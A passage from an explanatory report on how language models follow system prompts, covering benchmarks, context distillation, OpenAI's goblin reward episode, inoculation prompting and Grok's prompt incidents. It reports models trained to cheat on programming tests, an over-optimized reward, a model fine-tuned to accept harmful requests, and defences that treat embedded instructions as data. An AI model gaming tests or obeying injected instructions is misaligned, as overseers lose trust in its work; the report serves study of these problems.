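The chain of command therefore describes what OpenAI wants, and training achieves it only in part. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec is usually up to three months ahead of OpenAI's models. Training can also teach the wrong behavior by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model that gave the right answers in training may have done so for the wrong reasons and may behave differently in a new situation.

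### Defaults that should yield to context

OpenAI intends some of its instructions, called guidelines, to be overridable without an explicit request. In the October 2025 Model Spec, avoiding swear words was a guideline, and a user implicitly overrode it by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Background knowledge or what the model knows about the user can also override a guideline. OpenAI makes as many of its instructions guidelines as possible because it doesn't want to be paternalistic.

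Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, so only an explicit instruction can change them. The model may answer more casually when a user swears, but it should not change its account of the facts because a user clearly hopes a conspiracy theory is true. OpenAI wants changes to these defaults to be visible, which they wouldn't be if the model inferred them from the tone of the conversation.

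A change of tone is therefore not always a failure of steering. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reported that ChatGPT had sworn in a chat about an animated series. The journalist considered this unprompted, though he had already written "God damn" himself. The model may have adapted to his tone, as the guideline allowed. But the pirate example was already in the October 2025 document, so the guideline alone doesn't explain why he and his colleagues noticed the change only in August. The model could have changed so that it needed less context to set the guideline aside.

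Whether a company's chatbot has failed by swearing at a customer depends on the level of the instruction involved. If a parcel company writes "never swear" in its system prompt, the instruction has developer authority, and a bot that swears back at an angry customer has failed. If the company wrote nothing about language, the same reply may be within the defaults. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the October 2026 update removed most of the detailed advice on style because OpenAI wants style to follow each user's preferences, language and culture. This gives a company that needs a particular tone more reason to ask for it explicitly.

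### What companies put in system prompts

The parcel company's instruction is a single sentence, but the prompts of widely used chatbots can be as long as a short book. In *Claude's System Prompt*, dbreunig (2025) counted 16,739 words in a prompt that a user, Ásgeir Thor Johnson, had obtained from Claude, and 2,218 in the one for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. Johnson later collected prompts from several chatbots, which range from 2,300 to 27,000 words according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, which relays remarks from The Washington Post. RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) describes a 2026 Post article by Kevin Schaul on hidden prompts.

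At 1.3 tokens per word, 27,000 words come to about 35,000 tokens, or 3.5% of a one-million-token context window. Johnson obtained the texts from the chatbots themselves, so the texts may contain errors or gaps.

Most of the instructions concern the chatbot's personality or the company's policies. Claude's prompt forbids it to reproduce song lyrics, and ChatGPT's forbids certain stock phrases, such as "If you want". A prompt for OpenAI's coding tool Codex restricts talk of goblins. Prompts also describe the tools a model can use and how to use them, and some supply facts missing from the training data. For example, Willison (2026) quotes a notice in a Claude prompt about Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026, with the explanation that Claude knows of these events only from that notice.

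Smaller assistants also have rules. The prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained an average of 5.1 guardrails each. They counted only rules that a reply clearly either follows or breaks, such as "Respond only in English", and left out instructions like "be funny".

Companies use system prompts mainly because an edited prompt can apply to the next conversation, whereas a new training run takes time and money. After the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, its developer, xAI, removed a line from the system prompt that encouraged Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. When critics complained that Grok often relied on Elon Musk's posts, xAI added an instruction not to base opinions on his views. Neumann and colleagues note that providers often improvise such edits after something has gone wrong.

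Although a system prompt is easy to edit, the effect of an edit is hard to predict. Even the choice between "must" and "should" can change how a model responds. A prompt may also interact with instructions its author can't see. For example, a developer who uses OpenAI's models may not know what OpenAI has put in the system message.

Policymakers have begun to treat system prompts as something they can regulate. A US executive order on "woke AI" and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both mention them. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve. They warn that regulating the text may create a "false sense of control", because a prompt shows what its author wanted, not necessarily what the model will do.

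### Training a prompt into the weights

If developers no longer expect to change an instruction, they can use context distillation to train the model to behave as if the instruction were always in its input. The model first answers many messages with the instruction included. The developers then train it to give the same answers without the instruction.

Let c be the instruction, x a message and y an answer. The original model sees c and x and gives the answer with probability p(y | c, x). The new model sees only x and gives it with probability q(y | x). Training lowers the average of −ln q(y | x) over answers drawn from p. This average equals the KL divergence of p from q plus a term that doesn't depend on q, so it is lowest when the new model without the instruction matches the original model with it.

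Wallace and colleagues used this method for tasks such as summarizing a text, where the model should treat any instructions inside the text as data. They produced the training answers with an extra system message stating this rule, then trained the model on those answers without the message.

Plain distillation also copies the prompt's failures. If the model still obeys an instruction in the text 10% of the time with the extra message, a perfect copy would too. Wallace and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 check the answers and discarded the failures it found. If such a check catches nine failures in ten, only about 1.1% of the remaining answers are failures. A model trained on those answers can then do better than the prompted model that produced them.

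A distilled instruction takes up no space in the context window and doesn't have to be processed in each conversation. But the company can't remove it by editing a line of text, and someone who reads the system prompt won't see it.

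## How reliably do models follow a system prompt in short exchanges?

Models usually follow a short system prompt when the user's request doesn't conflict with it. They become less reliable as the developer adds rules. In a 2025 test, all six models obeyed the system prompt less than half the time when a user's message contradicted it. Newer models can follow far more rules of some kinds, but not of others.

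### Following many rules at once

Mu and colleagues measured how adding rules to a system prompt affects how reliably models follow it. They took the prompt of a real chatbot game, a text adventure inspired by *The Secret of Monkey Island*, and added 1 to 20 if-then rules. Each rule required the model to output a specific text under a certain condition. They then sent one message per rule to trigger it, and a simple program checked the replies. A run passed only if the model applied every rule correctly, and they did 100 runs for each number of rules.

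As the number of rules grew, the pass rates of all five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1) approached zero, even though none of the messages contradicted the rules or tried to trick the model. These are older models, so the results are dated.

The scoring is harsh because a run passes only if the model follows every rule. If a model follows each rule with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time passes a run with 20 rules only 36% of the time. With five rules, about the average in the real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected, it passes 77% of the time. A model that follows each rule 80% of the time passes a run with 20 rules about 1% of the time, so a pass rate near zero doesn't mean a model ignores its prompt. Still, a parcel company's chatbot that follows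 19 rules but breaks the one against promising refunds may cost the company money.

A run with 20 rules also needs at least 20 user messages, so the conversation gets longer as the number of rules grows. Some of the decline may come from this extra length.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) avoided this problem by testing newer models on a single reply. The models had to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, all of which a program could check. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. The rules were in the system prompt in half of the trials and in the user's message in the other half.

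For each number of rules, the table shows the percentage of 160 essays that broke no rule. The figures in brackets are the percentages we would expect if each rule were followed as often as it was when there were ten rules, and failures were independent.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 (88) | 24 (77) | 0 (60) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 (84) | 31 (71) | 2 (51) |
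| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 (72) | 12 (52) | 0 (27) |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 (53) | 10 (28) | 0 (8) |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 (35) | 9 (12) | 1 (1) |

Multiplication alone nearly explains the results for Qwen 27B. The other models did much worse than expected at 40 and 80 rules, so they must have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew. This decline is more striking because the added rules were mostly easier than the five fixed ones. One possible reason for the decline is that a short essay has limited room for required words. Eliav's preprint has not been peer reviewed, but its basic result agrees with earlier work.

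*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) had models write Python programs under several style rules. Claude 3.5 kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 20%.

### Why the limit depends on the kind of rule

In other tests of 2026 models, the maximum number of rules a model could follow at once ranged from about six to several thousand. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) used some of the hardest rules. A typical prompt required an essay about renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

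When given seven rules, GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, followed all of them less than half of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that point at six rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer. Having the model plan its answer first made no difference. Letting it correct its answer or try five times raised the limit by only one or two rules.

Averaged across all the models, the success rate per rule fell from about 71% with one rule to 41% with eight. Models followed all eight rules together 5.7% of the time. If failures were independent, as Vasileva says they nearly are, a 41% success rate per rule would give less than 0.1%. Part of the difference comes from averaging over unequal models. Suppose one model follows each rule 90% of the time and another 10%, with independent failures. The first would follow all eight rules 43% of the time and the second almost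 never, for an average of about 22%. Calculating from their average per-rule rate of 50% would give only 0.4%. A developer therefore needs figures for the particular model being used.

IFScale tests models with up to 500 rules of a much simpler kind, each requiring a particular word. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalyzed 5,993 of these reports and found a range from 7% to 69% across 24 model configurations. Claude Opus 4 included 45%, or about 223 words.

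*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports three patterns of decline as the list of words grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words, then quickly got worse. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o declined fastest at the start. Position in the list mattered most with 150 to 200 words, when models missed later words noticeably more often than earlier ones.

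These figures are also out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun from around May 2026. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, first repeated the test on three of the original models and got similar curves. The newer models then included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list:

- GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words with lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.
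- Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. With longer lists it sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote no report.
- Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of 5,000 words. A safety classifier also blocked many requests because the lists happened to contain combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", until Arize removed such words.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half of 2,000.

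This is a company's blog post, and it reports only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total. But the improvement at 500 words is too large to be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 thus handled thousands of rules in one test and fewer than seven in the other. Arize counted the share of words included, so a report that missed 50 of 5,000 still scored 99%, while Vasileva counted such a near miss as a failure. The tests also used different kinds of rules. A model can satisfy a keyword rule by including the word once, anywhere in the report, but it has to keep to a word count or avoid a letter until the end. Vasileva found that with each added rule, success on rules about structure fell about twice as much, relative to its initial rate, as success on rules about words. A parcel company can't infer from the keyword test that its bot will follow a long list of rules about refunds, tone and privacy.

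Kutomanov proposes a standard unit for comparing models, a rule to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Each replacement is either right or wrong, and the rules don't affect each other. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, or about half as many when every word needed replacing. The only figure so far is for an old model, and real rules are rarely so uniform.

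Tests with more realistic instructions often use a language model as the judge, which can inflate the scores. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues with ten instructions at once, in which a judge model accepted 65.7% of the answers and a program accepted 21.3%. Even with a judge model, models still fail some realistic tests. In AdvancedIF, a 2025 set of expert-written dialogues that includes system prompts, GPT-5 met all the criteria in about 78% of cases on average. In AgentIF, which uses long instructions from real agent applications, the best model at the time fully followed fewer than 30% of them.

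### Does it matter where the rule is?

For the System-IFEval test, Mu and colleagues moved requirements from the user's message to the system message. Each task has up to three requirements, such as including at least 12 placeholders in a résumé. The wording is the same in both positions, and no instructions conflict. The table gives the percentage of replies that met every requirement.

| Model | In the system message | In the user's message |
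|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.8 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 77.9 |

All six models did worse with the system message, though the difference for Gemini was negligible. Mu and colleagues suggest that Google may have given Gemini more training on system messages, but Google has not published the details.

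The pattern is less clear in the newer models that Eliav tested. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message instead of the system prompt raised the share followed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points for Qwen 35B, but lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points for Qwen 27B. It made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who can choose where to put the rules would have to test both positions with the model they use.

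### When the user asks for something else

A system prompt has to work even when the user wants something it forbids. To test this, Mu and colleagues created RealGuardrails, a set of 239 handwritten cases that use 14 system prompts based on those of real assistants. In one case, the assistant may only write sales emails, and the user asks for an email to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about canceling a subscription. GPT-4o explained that it only helps with sales emails, while the small Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

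The cases use no special tricks to make a model fail. GPT-4o judged whether each reply followed all the rules, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 134 replies. The pass rates were 83% for o3-mini, 65% for GPT-4o, 64% for GPT-4o mini, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 47% for Llama 3.1 8B.

These figures cover more than conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Some of the user messages agree with the system prompt, and about half of the cases add a list of banned words, which makes them harder. In those cases, a model can fail by using a banned word in an otherwise suitable reply.

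*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested conflicts between system and user instructions with pairs of rules that no reply can satisfy together. For example, the system message required at least 10 sentences, and the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. Other pairs concerned the language, capital letters, the number of words, and whether or how often to use certain words. The researchers combined six pairs with 100 tasks and tested each combination both ways, swapping which rule came from the system and which from the user. A program checked the replies.

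| Model | Follows a rule with no conflict | Follows the system's rule in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 41% |
| Claude | 84% | 30% |
| Llama 70B | 90% | 16% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 10% |
| Qwen | 86% | 10% |

The figures without conflict are for short, simple prompts, and the conflict figures are averages over several ways of writing the prompts.

A model that picked one of the two rules at random and always satisfied it would score 50% in the last column. All six models scored lower, partly because some replies satisfied neither rule. For example, a model might write in English and add a French translation when one message demanded only English and the other only French. But a model that gave both messages equal weight and made ordinary mistakes would still score far higher than the lowest-scoring models did.

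In some of these conflicts, a developer might be happy for the model to follow the user. A company that asks for at least 10 sentences may not mind if a customer wants a shorter answer. Geng and colleagues therefore also tried a system message that told the model it must always follow the rule. With simple prompts, this raised compliance from 47% to 64% for GPT-4o and from 14% to 32% for Llama 70B, but only from 10% to 12% for Qwen. Unclear intent explains some of the failures, but many remained even with the explicit message.

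The models rarely pointed out the contradiction between the system's rule and the user's. Llama 70B did so most often, in 20% of its replies, and when it did, it still followed the user's rule more often than the system's (38% against 31%). GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12% of its replies. Those replies almost never followed the user's rule alone, but about half satisfied neither rule.

These results are for models from 2025 and earlier, and later training has improved how models handle conflicts. But even after the hierarchy training by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini resolved about one in 20 conflicts between developer and user instructions the wrong way, which matters to a company whose bot handles thousands of such requests. We can't compare this rate directly with those of Geng and colleagues because the tests differ.

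### What reasoning improves

Mu and colleagues tested whether writing out intermediate steps before answering helps models follow a system prompt. They compared o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out such steps, with GPT-4o, which answers directly. The table gives the percentage of cases each model passed.

| Test | Main difficulty | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor cases | Finding the relevant rule despite unrelated text | 54.6 | 81.5 |
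| Handwritten cases | Mixed | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| System-IFEval | Meeting exact requirements | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| System-Rules | Keeping a rule when the user wants to break it | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| TensorTrust | Protecting an access code from the user | 85.6 | 84.7 |

Reasoning helped most in the distractor cases, where the model had to retrieve a rule from earlier in the text. It also helped in the Monkey Island test, which requires the same skill. On the two tests that mainly involve resolving a conflict, o3-mini did about as well as GPT-4o.

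GPT-4o had less room for improvement on those two tests, so we should also compare failure rates. o3-mini failed 59% less often than GPT-4o on the distractor cases, 22% less often on System-Rules, and slightly more often on TensorTrust. High starting scores therefore don't fully explain the difference between retrieving a rule and resolving a conflict. But o3-mini and GPT-4o may differ in ways other than reasoning.

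DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a closer comparison because they come from the same pretrained model and only R1 has reasoning training. R1 scored 21 points higher than V3 on the distractor cases, 9.5 points higher on System-Rules and 7 points higher on TensorTrust. So reasoning training may help with conflicts too, though again less than with retrieval. R1 still did poorly overall, passing 47% of the handwritten cases. Its chat template adds the system message to the start of the conversation without a marker of its own, and Mu and colleagues conclude that following system prompts was not a major priority for DeepSeek.

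### Why the research disagrees

Neumann and colleagues reviewed papers from 2022 to 2025 and found conflicting claims about whether system-level instructions achieve particular goals.

Papers disagree, for example, about whether explicit instructions align a model with its developer's values. Some report that such instructions reduce unsafe output, while others report that models remain unsafe for their intended use despite them. Papers also disagree about ease of use. One praises being able to change a model's behavior instantly by editing a prompt, while another warns that "users are essentially operating blind". The review sorts the papers' claims without rerunning their experiments, so it shows the extent of the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

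Wallace and colleagues found that a model did better with hierarchy training than without it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues found that models fell far short of always putting the system message first. Both can be right because they judge models by different standards, and GPT-4o mini fits both findings. Mu and colleagues report that OpenAI trained it with the methods of Wallace and colleagues. It had the best average in *Control Illusion*, but it followed the system's rule in only 46% of the conflicts.

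## Can a system prompt correct or change a trained habit without side effects?

A system prompt can weaken a trained habit, but the habit stays in the weights and may still affect the model's responses. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt that told the trained model to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%. Prompts can also change behavior that their writers didn't mean to change, as xAI found with Grok.

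### How the goblins spread

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI didn't find this alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase.

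The company then noticed that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

The published part of the Nerdy prompt doesn't mention goblins. OpenAI traced the model's mentions of them to a reward used in reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. This is a small example of an over-optimized reward.

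OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. The absolute increases could still have been very different. For example, if goblin mentions doubled from one to two per 100 responses with the prompt, they might have doubled from one to two per 7,800 without it. Similar proportional increases could occur if training added the same amount to the logit of "goblin" in every context, because that multiplies the probability of a rare word by nearly the same factor everywhere. OpenAI doesn't give a mechanism, but notes that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behavior stays within the condition where training rewarded it.

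Because the reward favored goblins, the model mentioned them more often during training. OpenAI then used some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made goblins even more likely. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

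OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did with that setting off. Employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt, which required no retraining. The instruction, which Willison reproduces, bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

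### Did the instruction work?

OpenAI's account includes no measure of how well the instruction worked. According to in.gr, the instruction seems to have solved the problem, but the report cites no test. Arena, a site where users compare models, plotted creature words in answers from GPT models. Arena's own prompts don't ban these words, so the plot is evidence of GPT-5.5's habit but not of the instruction's effect.

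The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an informal test of five GPT models with and without the Codex prompt, using ten answers per question. When the models had to name a creature starting with G, the prompt reduced GPT-5.2's goblin answers from five to one but raised GPT-5.4's from none to three. On a question about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins with or without the prompt, so that question couldn't show whether the prompt's ban on goblins suppressed them.

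The Codex prompt may have had a side effect. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. The prompt contains many other instructions, so the goblin ban may not be the cause.

### Telling a model not to use a word

Telling a model not to use a word might backfire because the instruction puts that word into the model's input. People who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more, an effect that *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) calls ironic rebound.

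*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested for a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The 2,500 prompts each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana measured the probability of that word without a ban, then added an instruction not to use it and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The model used the banned word in 5% of answers when the word's original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. The ban therefore helped, but the model still often gave the answer that was most likely without it.

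Naming the banned word raised its probability in 27% of the prompts where the ban failed and 13% of those where it succeeded, or about one prompt in six overall. Priming therefore occurs, but it doesn't explain most failures. It matters most for words the model was unlikely to use anyway. In 1,004 prompts, the word's probability without the ban (P₀) was below 20%. The ban succeeded in 942 of these, lowering the probability by an average of only 2 percentage points. In the other 62, it raised the probability by an average of 41 points. The average change across all 1,004 prompts was therefore close to zero.

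Rana also measured how parts of the network changed the banned word's logit. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier text, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. For prompts with a high P₀, the last layer's feed-forward part added 9.7 to the logit when the ban worked and 12.4 when it failed. The attention part subtracted only 1.2 when the ban worked and 0.8 when it failed.

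Bans worked better in longer answers that left more room for alternatives. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Without a ban, 34.0% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions avoided all the forbidden words and their related forms. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt raised this to 91.2%. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, the figure rose from 24.7% to 72.2%. With reasoning, the model reached 97.4% under the ban.

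Candussio and colleagues also used software to block the forbidden words during generation. Another copy of Gemma had the target word among its ten likeliest guesses for 17.0% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% when the ban was only in the prompt. The researchers suggest that the instructed model writes overly cautious descriptions, but the difference is only about 11 cards.

Evidence from models' internal states also suggests that banning a concept weakens it without removing it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a banned concept was easier to detect in these states than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder than one it mentioned without a ban. In a few attention heads, the ban seemed to strengthen the concept instead, as ironic rebound would predict.

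When models write code, their existing habits matter more than the wording of the rule. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed over 99% of constraints that matched how they usually write code. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against those habits, regardless of wording. Positive instructions such as "use X" seemed easier to follow than "do not use Y". Rana likewise suggests not naming the banned word, but didn't test this.

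### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

In inoculation prompting, which two groups developed independently in 2025, developers ask the model for an unwanted trait during training and leave the request out when people use it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once that prompt was removed, but still often used capitals.

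Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes Spanish less surprising, so training has less to change. The usual training loss for a token is −ln P, where P is the model's probability for that token, and its slope with respect to the token's logit is P − 1. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, the slope is −0.99, and training pushes the logit up strongly. If the prompt has already raised the probability to 95%, the slope is only −0.05.

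This explanation requires the prompt to describe the trait, and the experiments support that. When Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, the models also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A system prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of this, but a nearly identical prompt without that detail did not. They also taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish. A similar prompt for capital letters worked less well.

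Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a Qwen model on programs that passed a visible test but failed others. Without inoculation, the model learned to cheat in the same way. When the training prompts asked for such programs, it cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four prompts, it programmed better than the original model, although every training example was a cheat.

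Prompts that brought out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training usually inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the base model had no instruction training and didn't follow the prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out harmful traits, possibly because the models refused. Small changes in wording can matter. In a test about agreeing with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

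The Nerdy prompt may have failed to confine goblin mentions to responses given under it partly because it asked for playfulness and not for creatures. The model would then still have been unlikely to mention goblins under the prompt, so training would have had a lot to change. But the comparison with inoculation is loose, since both inoculation papers used supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI's goblin reward was part of reinforcement learning.

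Inoculation has its own side effects. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it made the models more willing to produce the unwanted behavior on request. Tan and colleagues found that even a system prompt that didn't ask for malicious answers could bring them back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts did this more when they put the model into an internal state similar to the one it had during training, and that similar wording was a weaker predictor.

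### What ties a behavior to its prompt

Zhao and colleagues propose that a trained behavior spreads more widely if the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions. They trained two small open models on four behaviors, including mentioning goblins, under each of 15 system prompts, making 120 trained models in all. Before training, they averaged the model's internal states over 10,000 web texts for each prompt and measured how far each average was from the average for the default persona.

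After training, the researchers calculated how often the behavior appeared under the training prompt, minus its average rate under other prompts. A large gap means the behavior stayed tied to its prompt. The gap tended to be larger when the training prompt was further from the default persona, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Even at 0.72, distance explains only about half of the variation in the gap. The goblin habit, for example, spread widely to other prompts when it was trained under "You are a helpful assistant".

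The researchers also tested the idea by changing the distance. They first trained a model to give its default answers under a playful persona prompt, then taught it each behavior under that prompt. The gap for agreeing with users' wrong answers fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points, and the gap for cheating on programming tests fell from 18.5 to about zero. The goblin gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so something besides distance must have kept the goblin behavior dependent on the prompt.

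The apparent conflict with OpenAI's experience comes from a difference in measures. OpenAI's goblin mentions also remained mostly tied to the Nerdy prompt, with 78 times as many per response under that prompt as without it. But the other 97.5% of responses contained a third of all goblin mentions, enough for users to notice.

Developers who control training can also limit the spread directly. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that keeps a chosen persona close to its original behavior. In reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, while keeping the gains in accuracy.

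### A few lines that changed Grok

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorized change made to Grok's prompt on May 14. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the person who made it had bypassed the company's review process.

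xAI restored the earlier prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But it didn't publish the text of the unauthorized change, so outsiders couldn't test whether those words would have caused the replies.

In early July 2025, xAI added public instructions telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate (Fortune, 2025). On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

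xAI's later explanation blamed different text. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, the company said that a code update on July 7 had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find which of them mattered and identified three, which told Grok:

- to be blunt and not worry about offending the politically correct (the line that xAI then removed)
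- to pick up a post's tone, context and language and mirror them in its reply
- to answer as a person would and hold the user's interest, without repeating what the post had already said

None of these lines is an instruction to write antisemitic posts. xAI said the instruction to reflect a post's tone made Grok continue hate speech in a thread when it should have refused. A parcel company could easily write a similar line to make its bot sound friendlier. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised by Grok's behavior, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered text from the internet.

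xAI's list of the three lines includes no figures from its experiments, so outsiders had to take the diagnosis largely on trust. They could follow changes to the public prompts, however, and The New York Times tested Grok's answers as these changed. By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, The Decoder reports, especially on government and the economy. On social topics such as abortion, they still leaned left. These tests don't explain the antisemitic posts, since xAI had already removed the old instructions, and xAI may have changed more than the prompt between tests.

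The posts caused another problem after xAI had fixed the prompt. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI edited the system prompt again in response (Willison, 2025).

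## How far do models drift from their instructions in long conversations and tasks?

Drift depends heavily on the model and the instruction. In a test with conversations of up to 50 turns, one Google model's compliance fell from 74% to 32% as the conversations got longer, while another's hardly changed. Agents based on recent models kept to their goal in a trading simulation where older ones had drifted, but many drifted when they took over from an agent that had already done so.

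To measure drift, a tester has to compare early and late replies to questions of similar difficulty. If the parcel bot correctly handles a question about delivery times in the third message but fails on a request for relationship advice in the sixtieth, it may have failed because of the type of request and not the length of the conversation.

A model can correctly recall a rule and still break it, so asking it to repeat its instructions isn't enough to check for drift. The parcel bot, for example, might tell a customer that it only discusses deliveries, then go back to giving relationship advice. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) therefore measures recall and compliance separately.

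### Two copies of a chatbot in conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user, and the other was the chatbot under test. In one example, the simulated user had instructions to be very joyful, and the tested chatbot had instructions to reply only in French.

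The conversation ran for eight rounds, and each copy sent one message per round. The researchers then went back to every round, replaced the user's message with a probe question, such as what a tourist should do in London, and had the tested chatbot answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French. The probe never became part of the conversation, so it couldn't influence later rounds.

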